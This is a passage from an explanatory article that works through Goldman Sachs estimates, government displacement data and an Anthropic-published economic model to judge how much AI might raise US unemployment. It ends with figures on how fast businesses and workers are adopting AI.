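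Press reports have made the figure sound worse. Briggs first said the 9% would be "reallocated to new positions", but PYMNTS headlined its report *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Lichtenberg pointed out that the bank's October note called the workers displaced.

The increase from 6–7% to 9% seems to reflect a different way of counting, since the 15% productivity gain had not changed. The revised method counts everyone whom employers push out, including people who never become unemployed, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026). A Chinese financial journalist, 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, gives the historical relationships that Goldman used. Each 1% gain in productivity from new technology has:

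- raised total job losses by 0.5 to 0.6% of workers
- reduced hiring by about 0.2% of workers
- raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at its peak, with the effect fading after about two years.

Multiplying the upper figure for job losses by 15 gives the 9%, and multiplying the hiring figure by 15 gives a further 3% drag on employment, which is also in the October note. The rise in unemployment depends on the gain in a typical year, because the effect of each year's gain fades. A 15% gain spread over ten years is about 1.5% a year, which would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 to 0.6 points (1.5 × 0.3 to 0.4). The effects of successive years would overlap a little, so the total could be somewhat higher.

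*Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* also includes the bank's harsher cases. The unemployment rate could rise by 1.2 percentage points if adoption is faster or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did. In a combined downside case it would rise by 2.4 points, which would still take it only from 4.2% to 6.6%.

All these conversions assume that workers displaced by AI will find new jobs about as easily as workers displaced by earlier technologies did. Goldman's historical data cannot show whether this is true.

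### A worked example, and a common mistake

The same result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose AI displaces 9% of the labour force evenly over ten years, or 0.9% a year. The rise in unemployment is then:

Rise = share displaced each year × years each person stays unemployed

If displaced workers are unemployed for six months on average, the unemployment rate rises by 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45 percentage points. The table shows the result for longer periods.

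| Time each displaced worker is unemployed | Extra unemployed people | Rise in unemployment | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 million | 0.45 points | 4.7% |
| 12 months | 1.5 million | 0.9 points | 5.1% |
| 2 years | 3 million | 1.8 points | 6.0% |
| 5 years | 7.5 million | 4.5 points | 8.7% |
| Until the end of the decade | 15 million | 9 points | 13.2% |

Only the last row reaches a tripling. To get to 12.6%, more than nine in ten of the displaced workers would have to be unemployed at the end of the decade, including those who lost their jobs in the first year. They would also have to keep looking for work all that time. (The sum changes if the losses come in a rush, and Goldman expects them to cluster in recessions.)

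Fifteen million people over ten years is 125,000 a month. By comparison, employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million people in June 2026, and 5.3 million people in total, including those layoffs, left their jobs that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026). AI would therefore increase layoffs by about 7%.

A ten-year total of lost jobs can't simply be added to the current unemployment rate, because some of the people who lose jobs will find new ones. McIntyre made a similar mistake in *AI Threatens 20 Million US Jobs* with the Iceberg Index's figure of 11.7%, which he took to be a share of jobs. He wrote that losses on this scale could raise unemployment to 18%, and that adding the current 4% would bring it to 22%, "a Great Depression level". He also made a smaller error in the arithmetic, since even on his reading of the index,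 11.7 plus 4 is only about 16%. The 18 may have come from a number of people, since 11.7% of his 150 million workers is 17.6 million.

### How long displaced workers stay out of work

Every two years the government surveys people who lost their jobs in the previous three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people lost jobs for these reasons from 2023 to 2025. By January 2026, 67.6% of them had work, 19.3% were unemployed and 13.1% had left the labour force.

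These shares give a rough estimate of how long people were out of work. If the job losses were spread evenly over the three years, the average displaced worker spent 19.3% of the 36 months after losing a job unemployed, or about seven months, and about another five months outside the labour force. The six months of unemployment in the worked example is therefore a little low, but twelve would be too high.

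Workers who lose AI-exposed jobs may do worse. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a Goldman study that used the same survey. The study found that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. An extra month would bring the average time to find work to eight months and the rise in the unemployment rate to 0.6 percentage points.

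That study is weak evidence about AI itself, because people in exposed occupations can lose their jobs for other reasons, such as a technology company having hired too many staff. The one-year figure must also rest on few cases, because at the time of the survey in January 2026, only people displaced at the very start of 2025 had been out of work for a year.

Displaced workers are more likely to find new jobs when the economy is strong. Among people who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1% of those displaced from 2023 to 2025 were working again by January 2026. The share was 70% in the strong job market of early 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed*, 2020) and 61% in January 2014, during the slow recovery from the financial crisis (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013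 were reemployed in January 2014*, 2014). In January 2010, soon after the crisis, it was 49%. A tripling of unemployment based on Goldman's 9% would require almost no displaced workers to find new jobs within three years, far fewer than did so even then.

### Lower pay and leaving the labour force

People who lose a job and find another often earn less than before. Of the long-serving workers who lost a full-time job from 2023 to 2025 and had another by January 2026, about 49% earned at least as much as they had in the lost job, down from 62% in the previous survey.

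The earnings losses can last for many years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes a study that followed more than 20,000 Americans in two generations. In the ten years after workers lost a job to technology, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of workers displaced for other reasons. Many had moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their old job had also made their skills less valuable. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others.

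Studies of mass layoffs find larger losses, partly because they cover long-serving workers. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling companies lost about 25% of their annual earnings in the long term. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that laid-off men lost a total of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the following decades if the layoff came when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

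The surge of imports from China after 1990, known as the China shock, shows that a lasting loss of jobs can add little to the unemployment rate. In a 2013 paper, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced more and less Chinese competition. They found that for every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with jobs fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The share who were unemployed rose by only 0.2 points, while the share outside the labour force rose by nearly 0.6. In later work they found that employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019.

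Nationally, unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006, in the middle of the China shock. Other regions and industries were hiring, and many of those who lost their jobs had stopped looking for work. AI could have a larger effect on the national rate. Goldman expects it to displace 15 million people, while Chinese imports eliminated about 2 million jobs over roughly a decade, by common estimates.

### What if AI takes the next job too?

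The strongest reason to doubt these reassuring calculations is that workers displaced in the past could usually move into other jobs. Goldman looked at 25 occupations that technology hit especially hard, including file clerks, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% within five years, and by nearly 60% for photo processors, according to 赵. But a file clerk could still become a receptionist or a claims handler.

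Others share Amodei's view that AI could close off those alternatives too. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warns of AI "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", and the economist Anton Korinek warns of people left with "nothing to switch to".

In the flow formula, this would lower the job-finding rate for everyone looking for work. The worked example leaves this out because it adds displaced workers to an unemployment rate that otherwise stays at 4.2%. With the separation rate at 1.3%, a fall in the job-finding rate from 30% to 20% would raise unemployment to 6.2%. That 2-point rise is larger than the effect of Goldman's 15 million displaced workers if each were unemployed for a year. A fall in the job-finding rate to 15% would raise unemployment to about 8%.

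Briggs argues that the economy could absorb 15 million displaced workers over a decade if it created jobs 5% faster. It already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so a 5% increase in job creation would add 1.5 million a year. He also points out that technology has accounted for about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years by creating new kinds of work. Without that increase, however, losing an additional 1.5 million jobs a year would turn a net gain of 1 million into a net loss of 500,000.

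Neil Thompson of MIT, a guest on the same podcast, gives a reason to think AI will open some occupations to displaced workers. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, which was knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the work, so there are now far more drivers, counting Uber's, but they earn less. Spell-checkers instead automated the easy part of a proofreader's job, which left fewer proofreaders on higher pay. If AI more often takes over the expert part, displaced workers may find new jobs fairly easily and suffer mainly through lower wages.

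Physical work may also provide jobs for displaced workers. Acemoglu, who was also on the podcast, estimates that it makes up about half of the work in the US economy, and AI would need much better robots to do it. It is less clear whether office workers could or would take these jobs. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that people displaced from knowledge industries may not suit the jobs most in need of workers, such as cleaning, home healthcare and electrical work. He expects growing demand for power to create about 500,000 jobs by 2030, far fewer than 15 million.

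If AI were already closing off other jobs to office workers, those who are displaced should be finding it harder than other displaced workers to get new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found little sign of this in January 2026. Among long-serving displaced workers, 69.2% of those from sales and office jobs were working again, as were 65.3% of those from management and professional jobs and the same share of those from production and transport jobs. The only worrying sign was that the share of displaced professionals who were unemployed had risen to 20.4%. But these workers lost their jobs before 2026, and by October only 23% of US establishments had built AI into any of their regular work, so these figures are only an early test.

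## What does a full model of AI and unemployment assume and find?

Goldman Sachs estimates how many workers AI will displace, then uses past experience to estimate how soon they will find other jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates both from assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it. Its model follows the US economy month by month to the start of 2030.

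The economists run the model for three scenarios. Unemployment reaches 3.9% in the "modest" scenario, 4.6% in the "substantial" one and 11.9% in the "extreme" one, which would roughly triple unemployment in under four years. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think today's data cannot rule any of them out. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper.

### What goes into the model

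The model splits workers into two groups. The first group, 62.4% of workers, is in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and AI affects only the tasks in those jobs. The second group is everyone else, including electricians, cooks and drivers. People who lose cognitive jobs have to find work mostly in the second group, and unemployment rises because that takes time.

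Six inputs differ between the scenarios and do most of the work:

- Exposure (m): the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI could do or speed up.
- Adoption (d): how often people actually use AI for those tasks. Lawyers review many contracts, for example, and may use AI for only some of them.
- Cost saving (a): how much cheaper a task becomes when AI does it or helps with it.
- Automation share (ψ): the fraction of AI's work that it does by itself. In the rest, it helps a worker.
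- New tasks (ρ): how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.
- Search discount (μ): how effective a job search is in the other group of occupations, compared with a search in the worker's own group. A value of 1 would mean that changing group is no harder.

| Input at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
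| Adoption (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving (a, in logarithms) | 26% (0.30) | 36% (0.45) | 55% (0.80) |
| Automation share (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The starting values draw on data, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. Exposure starts at 14% in mid-2026, the average of Anthropic's observed exposure scores. Adoption starts at 10%. The Census Bureau found in late 2025 that 18% of firms used AI, but the economists chose a lower number because those firms use it for few of their tasks.

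For the automation share, the economists looked at how people use Claude. About half of the use in Anthropic's chat app looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use by companies that connect their own software to Claude. The extreme scenario's 90% would require AI agents to do most of this work unsupervised. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, seems to doubt that this is happening now. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, he told an audience at Harvard in September 2026 that Anthropic's data pointed more to a technology that makes skilled workers more productive than to one that replaces them on a large scale.

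Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half its rate over the next thirty years. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which would be worse than either period.

The search discount has the weakest support. In government survey data from 2010 to 2019, about one in seven unemployed people who found work moved between the two groups, which implies a discount of 0.17. Managers and professionals moved less often, which would imply about 0.09. The extreme scenario uses 0.04, on the argument that changing occupation gets harder when many people try it at once. That argument seems reasonable, but no data support that specific value.

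### From AI use to displaced workers

Multiplying exposure by adoption gives the share of the economy's tasks for which people use AI. It is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The gain in productivity then follows from the same theorem that Acemoglu used:

Productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, because AI makes investment more profitable and companies build up more equipment.

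A second formula gives the number of workers who have to change group. It calculates how much employment in the second group must grow:

Required growth ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

The first term is the work that AI takes over completely, minus the new tasks it creates. The second is the labour that AI frees by making people faster. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly customers shift their spending towards whatever becomes cheaper, and the economists set it at 0.5. With σ at 0.5, if AI lets a team do its work with 10% less labour, customers want about 5% more of that work, and the employer needs about 5% fewer people.

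In the substantial scenario, the first term is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or 6.8%, and the second is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 0.7%. The number of jobs in the second group therefore has to grow by about 7.5%. That group has 37.6% of all jobs, so nearly 3% of workers must move into it.

This formula rests on the optimistic assumption that every job lost in cognitive work is eventually replaced elsewhere, because demand for builders, carers and mechanics grows as the economy gets richer. In the model, unemployment above the normal level consists only of people who have not yet moved to the new jobs. The model therefore cannot represent the possibility that there will be no jobs for them to move to, a fear Korinek himself has expressed.

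The paper does not show how much each input contributes to displacement, but this is easy to work out from its formula. The table starts from the extreme scenario and changes one input at a time to its value in the modest scenario. It uses the exact formula because the approximation gives results that are too low for changes this large.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Share of all jobs that must move |
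|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| Cost saving of 26% instead of 55% | 14.2% |
| AI automates 50% of the work it does, not 90% | 9.4% |
| One new task for every two automated, not zero | 6.4% |
| Exposure of 20% instead of 50% | 4.7% |
| Adoption of 20% instead of 60% | 3.9% |

The cost saving greatly affects economic growth but barely changes the number of workers who have to move. The assumption about new tasks affects that number far more. If AI created one new task for every two it automated, as technology has done since the late 1980s, displacement in the extreme scenario would fall by more than half.

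### One worker's search for a job

In the extreme scenario, AI can do most of the work of a claims handler at an insurance company. The company would keep all its claims handlers only if their pay fell a long way, but pay adjusts slowly. In the model, half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year, while AI keeps widening the gap. At the current wage the company wants fewer claims handlers, so it first stops replacing those who leave and then lays people off.

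She now looks for work in both groups of occupations. Her chance of finding a job in any month is:

f = (hires in cognitive jobs ÷ searchers for them) + μ × (hires in other jobs ÷ searchers for them)

By the paper's figures, her chance of finding a job in normal times would be 17.9% + 0.17 × 21.3%, or 21.5% a month. Her search would last between four and five months on average, and she would most likely find another office job.

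In the extreme scenario both parts of the formula shrink. Employers advertise no cognitive jobs while they are laying off cognitive workers, so the first part is zero. She could still apply to become a home health aide or an apprentice electrician. Employers in those fields badly need staff, but the model caps monthly hiring at 76% of searchers however many jobs are advertised, and it counts her search as only 0.04 of an experienced applicant's. Her chance of being hired is therefore at most 0.04 × 76%, or about 3% a month, and at that rate an average search lasts 33 months.

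That is far longer than the seven months or so that workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 typically spent unemployed. It also seems longer than the economists intended, because their rule for converting answers to a public survey into model inputs matches a discount of 0.04 to a search of about 13 months.

If she does become a home health aide, the model assumes she immediately earns the going wage for the second group, which is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Displaced workers often earn less in their new jobs, so the model understates what displacement would cost her.

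The substantial scenario is much milder, with cognitive employment falling by only 3.9% in three and a half years. In normal times, about 7% of cognitive workers leave their jobs and become unemployed each year, so employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing some of them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the paper's companion web page, 2.5% of workers are displaced in this scenario and 1.8% have already moved to the other group by 2030.

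### What the three scenarios produce

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
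| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | **3.8%** | **3.9%** | **4.6%** | **11.9%** |

The modest scenario adds a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate, too little to distinguish from normal monthly changes. Even the substantial scenario, with economic growth faster than in any year of the 1990s technology boom, adds less than one percentage point.

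In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises by 8.1 points, from the model's normal rate of 3.8% to 11.9%, which is just over three times as high. Tripling the actual mid-2026 rate of 4.2% would mean reaching 12.6%, slightly above the model's 11.9%. Adding 8.1 points to 4.2% would give 12.3%.

In today's labour force, the extreme scenario would mean about 22 million fewer jobs in cognitive occupations and about 8 million more in other occupations, leaving the remaining 14 million people unemployed. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes the same result as nearly 14% of workers losing their jobs to AI, with fewer than half of them finding new ones. The 17.9% unemployment rate covers people whose last job was cognitive. Among everyone else, unemployment falls from 5.4% to about 4% because employers in those occupations are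 short of staff.

Unlike in a typical slump, GDP would be a third larger than without AI, and electricians would do extremely well. Workers as a whole would earn almost exactly the same as without AI, and the entire gain would go to the owners of capital.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues test two of their assumptions separately. One is how slowly pay adjusts in cognitive occupations, which they call wage rigidity (ξ). When ξ is 0, pay falls at once to whatever level keeps people employed. When it is 0.9, pay takes about seven years to close half the gap to that level. The table shows the extreme scenario at four settings.

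| Wage rigidity (ξ) | 0 | 0.5 (main case) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

Of the inputs the economists tested, pay flexibility changes unemployment the most, by 12 points. If pay is fully flexible, unemployment ends up lower than it would be without AI, because nearly everyone keeps a cognitive job at a little over half the pay. If pay is very rigid, unemployment reaches 15.2%, well above a tripling. Pay flexibility has little effect in the substantial scenario, where unemployment rises only from 4.6% to 5.2% at the most rigid setting.

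Economists disagree on the right value. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests a value near 0.9, but pay for new hires is much more flexible. The choice of 0.5 is a compromise. The resulting 11.5% fall in pay is more realistic than it may sound, because it is relative to a path on which pay would have grown by nearly 6% by 2030. Ordinary inflation could therefore bring it about without employers cutting anyone's pay in dollars. It could not do the same for the 42% fall in the flexible case, which is best read as a theoretical limit.

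The other test varies how much investment responds when it becomes more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI if investment responds weakly, and 30.1% higher if investors supply as much capital as companies want at the usual return. The paper gives no unemployment rates for this test.

Wage rigidity had the largest effect of the inputs the economists varied separately. They did not vary the search discount, the automation share or the number of new tasks in this way, so one of those could have a larger effect. The search discount in particular could matter about as much as wage rigidity, because doubling it to 0.08 would double the claims handler's best chance of finding a job.

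### What the model leaves out

For a ten-year question, the model's most important omission is robots. It assumes that AI cannot do physical work, so the second group of occupations remains a refuge for workers, and pay there rises by a third. That higher pay would give employers a strong reason to buy robots. If robots became good enough, there would be fewer of these jobs and unemployment would be higher. The economists end their calculations in 2030 largely for this reason.

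The model also leaves out weak demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, so shop assistants and builders can lose their jobs too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. This makes the extreme scenario's unemployment rate too low, unless the government makes up the lost spending. Korinek argued in slides for the Bank of England that government spending and taxes are the best tools for this, and that interest rates are too blunt. On the other hand, the model also leaves out demand from building data centres, which creates jobs while the building lasts.

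The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, which would matter most during the transition, since employers tend to make their deepest cuts in a downturn. It includes no response from the government or the public either. Retraining could speed up moves between occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, both of which would slow displacement.

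The model overstates the official unemployment rate because in the model nobody gives up looking for work. In the China shock, about three-quarters of the people who lost work in the affected areas left the labour force. If the same share of the extra unemployed people in the extreme scenario stopped looking, the official rate would be about 6%, even though no more people would be working. Displaced office workers may be keener to keep looking than factory workers near retirement were, but some would surely stop.

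The division into two groups is also crude, because it counts nurses, doctors and teachers as cognitive workers although much of their work requires them to be physically present. When cognitive hiring stops in the extreme scenario, it stops in hospitals and schools too, which probably makes the unemployment estimate too high. Anthropic's web page suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses, but the model would not count that as leaving cognitive work. In the calmer scenarios, the grouping probably makes the estimate too low, because the model assumes a programmer can become a nurse as easily as she can find another programming job.

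### What the critics say

Anthropic sent a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor and Ben Moll, and has published some of their objections without attributing them. After several reviewers pointed out that AI might raise the returns to capital and that pay might diverge between the two groups of workers, Korinek and colleagues added both effects to the model. Anthropic lists other criticisms as unresolved and accepts that many are real limitations. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment than a scenario. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

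The most serious objection to the unemployment projections is that occupations exposed to AI might grow instead of shrinking. The model rules this out because it assumes that σ is below 1 and that at most one new task appears for each automated one. Neither term in the displacement formula can then be negative, so AI can never increase cognitive employment, however many new customers lower prices attract. All three unemployment rates are therefore of little use to a reader who expects exposed occupations to grow.

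Other critics focus on growth. Moll and another economist, Alex Imas, dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right, as Nolan reports:

- automation spreads far faster than it ever has
- people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap
- total demand keeps up with all the extra output
- no major AI-related cyberattack destroys trust
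- AI begins to improve itself by automating research

Moll has bet $40,000 of his own money on this view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses if US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario would be just fast enough for him to lose.

赵 reports that Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, said in the Harvard discussion with McCrory that the parts of the economy AI cannot automate may hold back growth in the rest. The model partly accounts for this. Because its σ is low, cheap cognitive work is of limited use without more builders and carers, which is why their pay rises so much.

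AI could add less to growth and still displace as many workers. If it made tasks only 26% cheaper, the productivity gain in the extreme scenario would fall by well over half, but 14.2% of jobs would still have to move. Acemoglu's "so-so" technologies likewise displace workers while adding little to productivity. The critics' doubts about the speed of automation matter more for unemployment, because slower adoption reduces both growth and displacement.

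Anthropic's commercial interest is also a reason for some caution about the model. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes the document Anthropic gave investors before its stock market debut. In it, the company valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and presented them as its main opportunity. A scenario in which AI does half of America's cognitive work supports that case to investors. The paper presenting the model is at least easy to check, because it prints its equations and the value of every input, and Anthropic's website lets anyone change the main inputs. Two of the paper's three scenarios are also far milder than what Amodei has warned of.

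### Other models, and the years after 2030

Other models give different results mainly because they assume easier moves between jobs or faster growth. Goldman Sachs's harshest case adds 2.4 percentage points to unemployment, less than a third of the rise in the extreme scenario. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth surges more easily than most economists expect. GATE offers an alternative to the extreme scenario's growth figures, but not to its unemployment rate.

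The model of Korinek and colleagues stops after less than half of the ten years in question, while AI use is still rising in all three scenarios. Their equations can be used to extend the substantial scenario to mid-2036. By then, people would be using AI for just over half of the economy's tasks, and nearly 19% of jobs would have had to move to the second group, compared with 14.6% by 2030 in the extreme scenario.

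The pace differs greatly between the two scenarios, however. In the extreme scenario, about half of the displacement comes in 2029, when AI displaces 7.5% of all jobs. In the extended substantial scenario, the share never exceeds about 3% in a year, and employers could achieve most of that by not replacing people who leave. In this model, whether unemployment triples depends less on how many jobs AI eventually takes over than on how many it takes over within two or three years.

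## How much does the speed of adoption change the answer?

If AI displaces 15 million Americans over ten years, most of them can find new jobs before the next group starts looking. If it displaces the same 15 million in one year, they all compete for the same vacancies. A slightly more exact version of the earlier worked example shows how much this matters:

Rise in unemployment = (D ÷ T) × d × (1 − e^(−T/d))

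D is the share of the labour force that AI displaces at an even rate over T months. The average displaced worker takes d months to find a job, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The first part is the earlier calculation, in months instead of years, and the part in brackets corrects for short periods. If AI displaces people for a year and the average search also takes a year, unemployment is still rising when the year ends, at 63% of the level where it would settle if displacement continued at that pace. Over ten years the correction makes almost no difference.

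Suppose AI displaces 9% of the labour force, Goldman Sachs's estimate, in three years instead of ten, and displaced workers take an average of a year to find a job. AI would then displace 0.25% of the labour force each month. Multiplying by the 12 months of searching gives a rise in unemployment of 3 percentage points, which the correction reduces to about 2.9. The table shows the same calculation for other periods, and how many people AI would have to displace to add 8.4 points and triple the unemployment rate.

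| Length of the transition | Rise from displacing 9%, 12-month search | Rise from displacing 9%, 24-month search | Share needed for a tripling, 12-month search | Share needed for a tripling, 24-month search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 84% | 42% |
| 5 years | 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 42% | 23% |
| 3 years | 2.9 points | 4.7 points | 27% | 16% |
| 1 year | 5.7 points | 7.1 points | 13% | 11% |

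If displaced workers take a year to find a new job, unemployment rises about six times as much when the same job losses happen in one year instead of ten. With one-year searches and losses spread over ten years, AI would have to displace 84% of the labour force to triple unemployment, far more than even the Senate staff's figure of 97 million jobs (57%). If searches take two years and the transition takes three, displacing 16% would be enough. That is close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which 14.6% of jobs move in three and a half years.

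Both search times are longer than today's average of about seven months. Goldman's study found, as Lichtenberg reported, that even among workers 35 and over, those who lost AI-exposed jobs took only about five weeks longer than others to return to full-time work.

The formula leaves out several things that would make a fast transition worse. It treats d as fixed, but if millions of people were looking for work at once, searches would take longer, even for people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. It also leaves out the further job losses that follow when people without wages spend less. D excludes graduates who can't find work, because they have no job to lose.

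Other omissions make the table too pessimistic. Some displaced workers would stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. Employers who cut slowly can also leave posts empty when people quit, so that nobody is displaced, though it is unclear how far they would do this. According to 赵, Goldman found that in the 25 occupations technology hit hardest in the past, jobs disappeared more because people left or were dismissed than because hiring slowed. The annual rate of departures rose in 19 of the occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. But departures include resignations, so the figures don't measure how many people lost their jobs involuntarily.

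The table also shows the rise at its peak, when the transition ends. If a one-year burst of displacement tripled the unemployment rate and job searches took a year on average, the 8.4-point rise would shrink to about 3.1 points a year later. A sudden shock could therefore push unemployment above 12.6% for only a few months.

### How quickly businesses and workers are taking up AI

The most regular measure of adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business receives it once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The bureau asks whether they have used AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the results collected in Kent Applied's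 *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each year, every business would be using AI in about nine years.

Two changes in the question's wording make the results harder to compare. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails and gave much lower figures. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The new term seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

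Large companies are more likely to use AI than small ones. Across six surveys to early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI, up from around 30% in February. The average for firms with one to four employees was 23.3%. AI use varies just as much by industry. In May, it was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

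A business counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on extra questions in the same survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed, such as sales or marketing. It also found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment, because big firms adopt sooner.

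Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption over the following six months fairly well. At the end of 2025 they expected the adoption rate to reach 22%, and by the middle of 2026 it was between 21 and 22%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their plans for the first half of 2025 had also been about right. However, six months is a short time, and these plans don't cover how many staff the firms expect to need.

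Surveys of workers give higher figures. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. About 30% used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or computer code) for their jobs in early 2025. The share rose to the mid-to-high 30s in the second half of the year and levelled off. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports another survey that put use at about 41% in November 2025, with the fastest growth in the latest quarter. The apparent plateau may therefore be a quirk of the first survey.

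The median user in the survey by Hartley and colleagues worked with AI for five hours a week. If that is typical and users work 40 hours a week, people use AI during only 4 to 5% of all working time, including the hours of workers who don't use it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030.

Executives expect AI to cut few jobs at their own companies over the next three years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and on average they expected a 0.7% reduction in employment. If US employers displaced 0.7% of the labour force over three years and each displaced worker took a year to find a new job, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

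### Why AI improves faster than employers adopt it

AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The share of businesses using AI grew by about two-fifths in nearly eleven months.

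The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

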